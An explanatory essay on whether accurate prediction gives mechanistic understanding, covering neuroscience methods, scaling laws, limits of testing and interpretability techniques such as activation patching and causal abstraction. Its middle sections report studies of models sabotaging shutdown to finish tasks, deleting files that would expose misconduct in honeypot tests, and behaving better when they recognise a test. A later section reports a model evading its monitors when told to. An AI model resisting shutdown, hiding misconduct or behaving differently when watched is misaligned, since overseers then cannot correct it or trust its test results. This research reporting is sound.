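Neuroscientists usually cannot check whether their methods give the right answer, because nobody knows how the brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying those methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) and their connections, and written a program that simulates each one. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, for ten seconds each, and treated the games as the chip's behaviours.

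They also knew what a good answer would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves numbers between small stores called registers or adds them in an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. The study tested whether the methods would lead anyone to this explanation, which electrical engineering students learn.

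Jonas and Kording first disabled each of the chip's transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. This resembles a lesion study, in which neuroscientists look at what an animal or a patient can't do after damage to part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. Transistors carry out simple steps such as addition, and a game fails if it needs a step that is missing, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

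Recordings were just as misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the most recently displayed pixel had a particular brightness, much as some neurons respond to particular sights, but the ones that Jonas and Kording picked out had no direct role in setting the brightness. Jonas and Kording also found that average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they could learn little from these about how information flowed.

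Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region improves forecasts of another's. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns, one matched the chip's clock and another matched its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they explain little about how it computes.

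The simulator shows that accurate prediction can come without understanding. It reproduces the voltage on every wire, so it predicts the chip's behaviour about as well as possible, and it completely describes the smallest parts and their connections. Yet somebody who had only the simulator could still have no idea that the chip contains an adder. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) excludes this kind of success by requiring a much shorter description than a full simulation, and the ability to change the system's behaviour with small, specific interventions instead of replacing the whole system.

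Many neuroscientists objected to comparing the microprocessor with the brain. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison provocative but misleading. A brain has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, it rewires itself as it learns, and its software cannot be separated from its hardware. He saw no reason to expect methods for studying one to work on the other. But the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the paper expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

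Some of Sejnowski's differences make brain research harder. Spare circuits make lesions harder to interpret, because removing one of two interchangeable parts has no visible effect. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* also criticizes the lesion test, arguing that removing every part one at a time may still not reveal what each contributes, because damage to one part has effects throughout a network.

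A better objection is that Jonas and Kording used the methods without a hypothesis. They accept much of this, writing that the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, and that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Their result therefore applies to collecting data in the hope that a mechanism will emerge, and does not rule out finding the mechanism by testing good guesses.

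Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley suspected that separate flows of sodium and potassium produced the nerve impulse. To test this, in the late 1940s they held the voltage across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre at a series of fixed levels and measured the electric currents that flowed through it. They then fitted equations to those currents. The equations had just four variables, according to The Transmitter. Hodgkin and Huxley used them to calculate that an impulse should travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres a second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The calculated speed was a real prediction, because they had not used any travelling impulse to fit the equations.

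### Models of the brain that predict more and explain less

The most accurate models of larger parts of the brain now come from machine learning. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that scientists give up understanding to gain this accuracy. She uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's test of intelligibility, under which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculations.

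One of her cases is the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Engineers decode its activity so that people with paralysis can move a cursor or a robotic arm. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction θᵢ and fires at the rate

rate = baseline + gain × cos(θ − θᵢ),

where θ is the direction the person intends to move. To decode the intention, a computer draws an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, makes the arrow longer the faster the neuron fires, and adds the arrows together. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, anyone can see that the movement will go down and slightly left. The assumptions are false, since real neurons do not all follow the cosine rule and their preferred directions are not evenly spread, but the method worked well enough for engineers to use it for decades.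 In later tests a recurrent neural network moved a cursor to its targets faster than the best linear rival. Its makers could not say in words how it related firing to movement.

Her other case is vision. Simple models of cells in the eye and the visual cortex add up the light falling on different parts of the scene. They predict the cells' responses to dots and bars fairly well, but not to photographs or films. A black-box network from Surya Ganguli's laboratory, trained on responses to 25 minutes of moving images, predicted responses to images it had never seen. Networks trained only on white noise, which looks like the snow on an untuned television, made fairly good predictions for natural scenes. The earlier models were easier to understand but did not generalise to unfamiliar inputs in this way.

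Chirimuuta thinks the trade-off in these cases is permanent. The neurons' responses depend on the outside world in a very complicated way, so an accurate model has to be complicated too. Even if someone wrote out the network's equation, it would have too many terms for a scientist to see what follows from it. She limits the claim to models of what neurons compute and to fields with a similar structure, and accepts that other sciences have models that are both accurate and intelligible. She also concludes that understanding does not require true models, since simple models provide it despite their false assumptions.

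In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that understanding a model is different from understanding the brain. They imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model uses two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model uses all five. She always forgets one factor and often muddles the calculation, but she still predicts the behaviour better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that she also understands it better. The example won't persuade anyone who agrees with Chirimuuta, because Crook and Kästner take better prediction as a sign of better understanding, which is the point in dispute.

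Their stronger evidence is a study of short-term memory by Kozachkov and colleagues, who trained two kinds of recurrent network to remember items during a delay. In one kind, connections could briefly change strength while the network was working. Both kinds kept the items in memory despite distractions, but when the researchers removed connections, performance declined more gradually in the networks with changeable connections. Those networks' activity also looked more like that of a monkey's prefrontal cortex. This supports the idea that short-term memory in the brain uses such changes. The researchers didn't need to understand the trained weights to reach this conclusion, because they had built in the difference between the networks themselves. A network can therefore help explain the brain while remaining largely opaque, but Chirimuuta is still right that knowing a decoder works does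 not tell anyone what the motor cortex computes.

### Which mechanistic knowledge paid off?

For the mechanisms that proved useful, researchers had changed the important part and seen the expected result. Mice given the fused gene developed leukaemia, and Hodgkin and Huxley controlled the voltage themselves. By contrast, the case for suppressing early heartbeats before CAST rested largely on the observation that patients who had more of them died more often.

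Some of the best evidence for imatinib's mechanism came from patients who relapsed. In some of them, the leukaemia returns because a mutation changes the enzyme BCR-ABL so that the drug no longer blocks it. Since a change to BCR-ABL can bring the cancer back, the enzyme was very probably driving it. Chemists therefore also knew that the next drug had to block the mutated enzyme. Imatinib does not work against one such mutation, T315I, but the later drugs ponatinib and asciminib do, according to *Current Advances in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Major Myeloproliferative Neoplasms*. A purely statistical model could have estimated how many patients would relapse, but it would not have helped chemists decide which molecule to make.

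None of this required a complete account of the system. Imatinib's developers needed to know about one enzyme and could ignore most of the cell. Jonas and Kording could observe every transistor in a microprocessor but learned little from them. The useful knowledge concerned a part through which most of the effect passed, and people still had to check it against an outcome they cared about. For a drug, that means counting deaths, since the drugs in CAST had passed every test before that one. Researchers can run similar interventions on parts of a neural network far more cheaply than a clinical trial.

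The philosopher Bryce Gessell questions whether explanation deserves such priority. In *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, he writes that he would choose a model that predicts who will get dementia over one that explains why people get it. That choice makes sense for someone who wants to plan their care or who already has a treatment to offer. But doctors could predict the usual course of chronic myeloid leukaemia long before imatinib, and most of their patients still died of it.

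## How far can a neural network be predicted from the outside?

Developers can forecast a new neural network's average error, many of its benchmark scores and often whether it will answer a particular question correctly, without knowing what any weight does. They base these forecasts on the many small networks they train before a large one and on the results of testing their models on thousands of questions.

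### Forecasting the average error

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each piece of a passage, a researcher takes the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and computes minus its logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers, so a lower loss means better prediction. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data:

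loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from small training runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain if model size and data were unlimited.

Compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is roughly 6ND, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less text. At the best split, adding 1% more weights would lower the loss by as much as removing 1% of the text would raise it, which means that αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. The part of the loss above E is then proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). If α and β were both 0.3, that power would be −0.15, and each hundredfold increase in compute would halve the loss above E.

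In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of language models falls predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale. They concluded that developers with more compute should enlarge the model much faster than the training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), early language models had too little training because of the 2020 advice. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which weights each team counted and how it tuned its small models. Both teams had fitted smooth curves to their own runs, so a good fit did not show which advice to follow.

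Careful forecasts of a network's loss now hold well beyond the training runs they are based on. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers of the Delphi language models registered a forecast in advance for their largest model, which has 25 billion weights and trained on 600 billion pieces of text. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. In a similar test on networks for particle physics, described in *Predict before you train* (2026), researchers fitted a law to small runs and then trained five more models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Their worst forecast missed by 0.66%.

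These percentages make the forecasts look a little better than they are, because the loss includes E, which training can't reduce. If the loss were 2 and E were 1.6, an error of 0.2% would be 0.004, or 1% of the 0.4 that training can reduce, which would still be very accurate.

The laws describe well-tuned models. Before training, engineers choose settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, and a bad choice can ruin a small model. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on a model of 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. A law appeared with 64 combinations, but it was accurate only with 256. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings. The share of combinations that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million.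 Lourie and colleagues still advise against relying on exact extrapolations from very small models, because small errors compound.

### From average error to particular abilities

The loss is an average over every kind of text, but most users want to know whether a model can do a particular job. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. Models that trained on the same data and reached the same loss tend to have the same abilities, but a developer can't predict from this what those abilities will be.

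*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how accuracy rises steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on some. No simple formula fits all of these patterns, so the researchers trained a second neural network to forecast accuracy from a model's past scores and its losses on individual pieces of text. This requires only the model's outputs, not its weights or activations. Over 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. As in Chirimuuta's examples from neuroscience, the more accurate forecaster is also harder to understand.

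In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what benchmark score a developer can expect from a given amount of training compute. They used results from about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a boundary score that only a small share of models exceed at each level of compute. They fitted the boundary to earlier models and tested it on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the expected share.

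In mathematical reasoning, however, the boundary kept moving up, as later models scored higher than earlier ones that used the same amount of compute. As in a mild case of the Lucas critique in economics, the relation between compute and scores depends on how developers train their models, and it shifts when they find better methods.

### Forecasting success on a single question

A user cannot tell from a benchmark score which questions a model will get wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' example, DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8% on a well-known mathematics test. Someone who knows only that average must give every question the same chance of success, even when one is plainly easy and another very hard. That forecast scores 0.5 on a scale where guessing also scores 0.5.

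Their own forecasters, which use ratings of what each question demands, do much better. The team compared them with two kinds of forecaster that work from the question's text, one using numerical summaries of the words and the other a language model with 8 billion weights that the team trained further. On familiar questions, the language model matched the demand-based score of 0.84, but it took 300 hours to train on a specialised chip, while a demand-based forecaster took four seconds on an ordinary computer. When the team withheld whole tasks, the language model scored 0.79 and the demand-based forecasters scored 0.81. When it withheld whole benchmarks, both text-based kinds lost much more accuracy than the demand-based forecasters.

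The demand ratings come from theories of human ability, and people can read them as reasons why a question is hard. They generalised better than forecasters that nobody can interpret, so an explanation can improve prediction in unfamiliar cases without describing the model's internals.

The forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that when they gave a 70% chance of success, the model succeeded about 70% of the time. The average gap between forecast and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point on familiar questions and 4 on withheld benchmarks. But the forecasts were worse at telling successes from failures on withheld benchmarks, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Scores for this ability fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their 63 tasks covered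 too few combinations of demands and included too few very hard questions. If so, a better set of questions would fix much of the problem, but they have not yet shown this, and every stronger model needs harder questions.

### A coarse theory of training

Researchers found scaling laws by experiment. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory to explain these laws is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the mathematics of training and predict summary quantities, such as a network's loss, the overall structure of its activations and the statistics of its final weights. It would not describe every weight, just as a theory of gases does not follow every molecule.

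One of their examples concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. Suppose the loss near its lowest point is ½sx², where x is the distance from that point and s is the curvature. One step changes x to (1 − ηs)x. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the lowest point and lands farther from it than before. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value. Theorists can explain why it stops there, but they cannot yet explain quantitatively why it rises in realistic networks.

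This prediction about a network's weights is accurate, but it provides no mechanistic insight because it gives no information about what any weight does.

The theory already has some practical uses. With a suitable mathematical set-up, the best learning rate for a narrow network is also nearly the best for a much wider one, so engineers can tune the narrow network and copy the setting. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory plays little part in the everyday work of building networks. No one can reliably calculate a scaling law's exponents, α and β, from the data and the network's design, so developers still have to measure them. The paper's title is therefore a forecast about research, supported by partial successes.

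Simon and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability as a partner to learning mechanics, and want learning mechanics to be the physics of neural networks and interpretability the biology. They think interpretability is still largely qualitative and relies on assumptions that a theory of training could test, for example that features correspond to directions in activation space, or that a circuit occupies only some parts of a network. The theory could also explain how circuits form during training, as evolution explains how organs came about. Interpretability researchers, in turn, find phenomena for theorists to explain. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. It might predict a model's loss very precisely without helping anyone judge whether the model will follow a particular instruction.

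### What clean tests can rule out

Developers mostly have to test a model to find out how it behaves, and they can learn only a limited amount from tests it passes. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester picks n of those uses independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, they can reject any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%, because the result would be surprising if p were that high. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tests without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

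After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, so a model used a billion times could still fail 300,000 times. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion uses would take 3 billion tests without a failure. When a single failure could be a disaster, developers need far more tests or another kind of evidence, such as using a network's internals to estimate how often very rare outputs occur.

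The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question are not 10,000 independent tests, and a clean record on exam questions puts no limit on how often a model will fail when it runs a company's computers. More tests of the same kind do not help. The problem is worse if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently.

### Why did Gemini resist being shut down?

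Sometimes testers can find the cause of a behaviour without examining the model's internals. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some language models sabotage a shutdown command to finish a task. This could mean the models try to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated a similar set-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*.

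The model had to fetch a series of mathematics problems by running a command, then submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, it received a warning that the next request would shut down the machine. If it complied by making that request, it could not submit its answers. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately, so even briefly checking the file system first counted as non-compliance.

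Gemini complied with shutdown messages in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the opening instructions warned that such a message might come and that the model must comply. The researchers then read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, and found that whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. This suggested that the prompt had left unclear which instruction took priority. The researchers rewrote the prompt to put shutdown above everything else, and compliance reached 100% over 1,000 runs. It stayed at 100% when they told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one.

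They also tried the original instructions with the shutdown request moved to the end, after the model had submitted its answers. This removed the conflict between the two instructions, and Gemini complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, both in this version and with the clearer prompt.

Stated reasoning alone would have been weak evidence, because it may omit what determines a model's actions. The changes to the prompt were interventions, and their results matched what the reasoning suggested. Together, the reasoning and the interventions established why Gemini resisted in this environment, without anyone examining its activations. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, and that bound applies only to that prompt. Palisade's clearer prompts reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and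 the DeepMind team confirmed that those prompts worked less well than its own.

It is harder to tell whether models have any general tendency to preserve themselves. One reader argued in the comments that the experiment showed only that explicit instructions outweigh the model's reasons for avoiding shutdown. The reader saw the danger in the reasoning itself, because shutdown interferes with almost any goal and developers cannot write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A defender of the study replied that a model can notice that shutdown would stop its current task without having learned to preserve itself in general. The results fit this simpler account, but Google DeepMind does not rule out a mild preference for survival.

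The method also needs reasoning that people can read and that reflects what the model will do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's stated reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors.

### When the model recognises the test

In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the original prompt, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This is another problem for testers, and Anthropic met a stronger form of it before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes an attempt to measure the effect using the model's internals.

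The researchers gave the model 100 "honeypot" prompts, invented work situations in which it has a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by deleting files that would expose its own misconduct. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none, but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Discarding those cases and counting the rest would work only if the model always wrote down its suspicion.

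They therefore looked for the suspicion in the activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of the model from partway through its later training, and used it to compare an early version with the final one. On several tests of misbehaviour, the features that had strengthened most included some that they labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". They chose ten features that seemed related to recognising a test, and made four more vectors from pairs of prompts. For one of these, they subtracted the model's activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario".

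They then steered the model away from each of the 14 vectors in turn and repeated the honeypot prompts. In every case, the model wrote less often that it was being tested. The rate of misbehaviour reached 8–9% with the most effective vectors, but most vectors produced rates of 1% to 5% or left the rate at zero. As a control, they did the same with ten random features at the same strength. Mentions of testing fell by less, and the model never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour did not come simply from disturbing the network.

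The result varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, or one to a few cases. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved on more than 40% of the same prompts. On prompts about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that the model's recognition of tests explains only part of its improvement over earlier models.

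Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that misbehaviour fell to 0% because the model recognised the tests, and that steering revealed a true rate of roughly 8%. This goes further than Anthropic's evidence supports. The 8% comes from the most effective of 14 steering vectors on one set of prompts designed to tempt the model, so it does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

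The experiment shows that a test with no failures can be misleading. With no failures in 100 prompts, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 3%, but that limit applies only when the model is as suspicious as it was in the test. Once the researchers reduced its suspicion, the rate could be nearly three times as high on the same prompts. Later models still recognise tests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Sonnet 5 writes about being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests and real use seem largely distinguishable from its internal activity, though the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest.

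### Insight or access?

A researcher with access to the activations can make the vector for "fictional" and "real" by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another. The Anthropic team did not need to know how the model detects a test, or how detection changes what it does next. Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team had by then moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, describes the result as an application rather than a gain in understanding, and adds that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, despite years of work on sparse autoencoders.

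The autoencoder still helped by showing that features related to fake content had grown stronger during training, which gave the researchers a reason to look further and some of the vectors to try. But much of the suspicion came from the model's mentions of tests, which anyone could see in its responses. Outsiders could also have tried to make the tests more realistic, though DeepMind's team thinks this will become very difficult as models improve. Steering avoids the need for a perfectly realistic test, but it requires access to the activations.

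So access to the model's internals was enough to change its behaviour, but it is less clear that it was enough to interpret the change. Anthropic considers whether its vectors mix recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, so that subtracting one removes some of both. It thinks this is unlikely, because the pairs of prompts do not mention good or bad conduct, but it cannot rule it out. In one example, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without any written reasoning about doing so, which is unusual for Claude when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have weakened the model's reasoning.

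A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know which account is right. If the vector removed only the recognition of tests, the clean result made the model look safer than it was. If it also removed some of the model's ethical caution, the clean result may have been accurate. The steered model misbehaves at the same rate either way, so the developer would have to find out which later steps in the network the vector affects.

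## How is a claim about a network's mechanism tested?

Researchers test a claim about a network's mechanism by making predictions, mostly about interventions. They work out what should happen if they change a certain part, then change it and look. They can use this method to investigate, for example, whether Anthropic's steering vectors removed only Claude's recognition of tests or also some of its ethical caution.

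Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so matching a network's outputs is not enough to confirm a claim about its mechanism. One pupil may look up 7 × 8 in a table while another adds up eight sevens, and both will write 56. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. An intervention can tell the two pupils apart, because a misprint in the table would change only the first pupil's answer.

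### Activation patching

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher wants to know where in the network the information about the landmark is at a given stage. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. The researcher can track the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" through three runs, here with invented numbers:

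1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt (the clean run) and save the activations. The difference is +4.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt (the corrupted run). The difference is −4.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one place, such as the tenth layer at the landmark's name, with those saved from the clean run. Let the network compute everything after that point as usual. The difference is now +2.

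The patch has restored

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75%

of the original difference. Repeating the third step for other layers and positions gives a map of the places that matter.

The result depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing a word with a similar one, as here, because the network then receives only ordinary inputs. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that setting activations to zero takes the network outside its usual range, so a change in the output may show only that the researcher has disrupted the network.

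The direction of the patch matters too, because a researcher who uses only one direction can miss parts that matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the procedure above denoising. In noising, the researcher copies corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks. Suppose the corrupted prompt names no landmark, and either of two parts can supply "Paris" by itself. Denoising either part restores the answer, but noising one part has no effect because the other still works. If the network needs both parts, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one does not restore it.

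Researchers can also predict that an intervention will not change the network's behaviour. In causal scrubbing, they replace activations in ways that should preserve the behaviour if their hypothesis is right. If the behaviour changes, the hypothesis is incomplete. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists causal scrubbing among the main methods of this kind.

### What a successful patch supports

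In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims to work out what each kind of evidence supports. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, that is an association, the lowest rung. Something earlier in the network might cause both the pattern and the refusal, just as a drop in air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings rain.

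If researchers replace the layer's activations and the model refuses more often, they have reached the middle rung. They know that intervening on that layer changes refusal on the prompts they tested. Other mechanisms may also produce refusal, and the same change may not work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

The top rung covers counterfactual claims about single cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a fully specified change, because researchers can run the same prompt through the network again with only that change. But they still have to decide how to remove a part of the network. They can set its activations to zero, to their average or to values from another prompt, and these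 methods may give different answers.

Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example when researchers called something "the circuit" after showing only that it was sufficient. Joshi and colleagues took verbs such as "encodes" in their usual sense, but some researchers may use them loosely, so the comparison does not show that half the findings were wrong.

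By this standard, a claim that Anthropic's vectors affect only whether a model recognizes tests would need more evidence, such as similar results on other kinds of test and no effect on unrelated ethical choices.

### Causal abstraction

Patching can show that a place in the network matters without showing what information it carries. In the Eiffel Tower example, the patched activations might represent the landmark, the country or the answer "Paris". Causal abstraction tests a specific hypothesis about what the activations represent. Researchers write down a simple causal model, guess where the network holds each of its variables, and check whether changing a variable in the model has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this framework for neural networks and describe it in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

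Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that suits a worked example. The input has four items, which are lists of numbers in the experiment but can be letters here. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. A simple model computes it in three steps:

L = whether items 1 and 2 match

R = whether items 3 and 4 match

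answer = "yes" if L and R are the same, otherwise "no".

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain group of neurons holds L. They run the network on a base input, AABC, and a source input, DEFF, and copy the group's activations from the source run into the base run. This is called an interchange intervention. They make the same swap in the simple model. In AABC, the first pair matches and the second does not, so L is true and R is false. The first pair in DEFF does not match, so the swap makes L false as well, and the model predicts "yes". Without the swap, the network should answer "no" to both inputs, so a "yes" after it is a distinctive result.

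Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer the simple model predicts:

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[network(bᵢ, group ← sᵢ) = model(bᵢ, L ← sᵢ)].

Here n is the number of swaps, bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source inputs of swap i, the arrow means "takes its value from", and 1[…] is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The table shows what would happen with base AABC if the group held L, held the final answer, or had no effect.

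| Source | Model's prediction | Group holds L | Group holds final answer | Group has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDEF | no | no | no | no |
| DDEE | no | no | yes | no |
| DEFG | yes | yes | yes | no |
| DEFF | yes | yes | no | no |
| IIA | | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A wrong guess about the group scores 50% here, so an IIA of 60% would be poor evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that at 100% the simple model exactly abstracts the network, and that a lower score measures how closely it approximates the network. But *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which swaps to test. With only DDEF and DEFG as sources, a group that held the final answer would also score 100%.

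Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger's team therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the new coordinates has the predicted effect as often as possible. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps they held back. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to the language model Alpaca. Asiaee credits that work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings.

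### Simulating a part from its description

A researcher who labels a neuron "names of fruit" also predicts which words will activate it. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to score such predictions. A language model reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a description of what they have in common. From this description alone, a model then estimates how active the neuron will be at each word of other passages. The score measures how closely the estimates track the real activations.

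Scoring a description by how well it predicts a neuron's activity is stricter than asking whether the label seems plausible. If a neuron labelled "names of fruit" also responds to the names of colours, estimates based on the label will miss those cases and the score will drop. The test is less strict than patching because it doesn't involve changing the network. A description may correctly predict when a feature is active even if the feature has no effect on the output, so Joshi and colleagues rank this evidence lowest. They also cite a 2025 finding by Thomas Heap and colleagues that such scores can be high even for random structure. A high score therefore means little until researchers know the score for a comparable random network.

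### Turning an explanation into a proof

IIA and simulation scores are averages over the cases researchers chose. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted a guarantee that covers every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Running such a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, establishes its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. But this takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and that number rises steeply with longer inputs.

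The team then worked out how the networks find the largest number. Attention gives each number a weight, and increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a number 5 larger than another gets about 480 times as much weight. The network copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest usually dominates. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This knowledge makes a shorter proof possible. Because attention averages its inputs, the team could prove that if a network correctly handles certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it also handles the more varied inputs made from the same numbers. There are far fewer of these simple inputs to check. The proof took about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than running every input, and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, compared with a true average of 99.92%. A proof that also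 used the way attention grows with a number's size took about 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

The guarantee falls below the true accuracy because the prover has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. A more faithful explanation leaves out less, so its guarantee can be closer to the true accuracy. For the shorter proofs, networks that more closely matched the simplified description of attention tended to get tighter guarantees at the same proof length. Compact proofs therefore measure understanding by how much accuracy a person can guarantee with a given amount of computation.

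The same caution makes the method hard to extend. When the team simplified several matrices separately and assumed the small errors would combine in the worst possible way, they overestimated the total error by orders of magnitude, which made the guarantee worthless. These networks also had only one layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two later studies that use compact proofs, but write that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

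### Different mechanisms that pass the same test

Competing explanations may pass the same test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two teams published explanations of the same network that both appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms.

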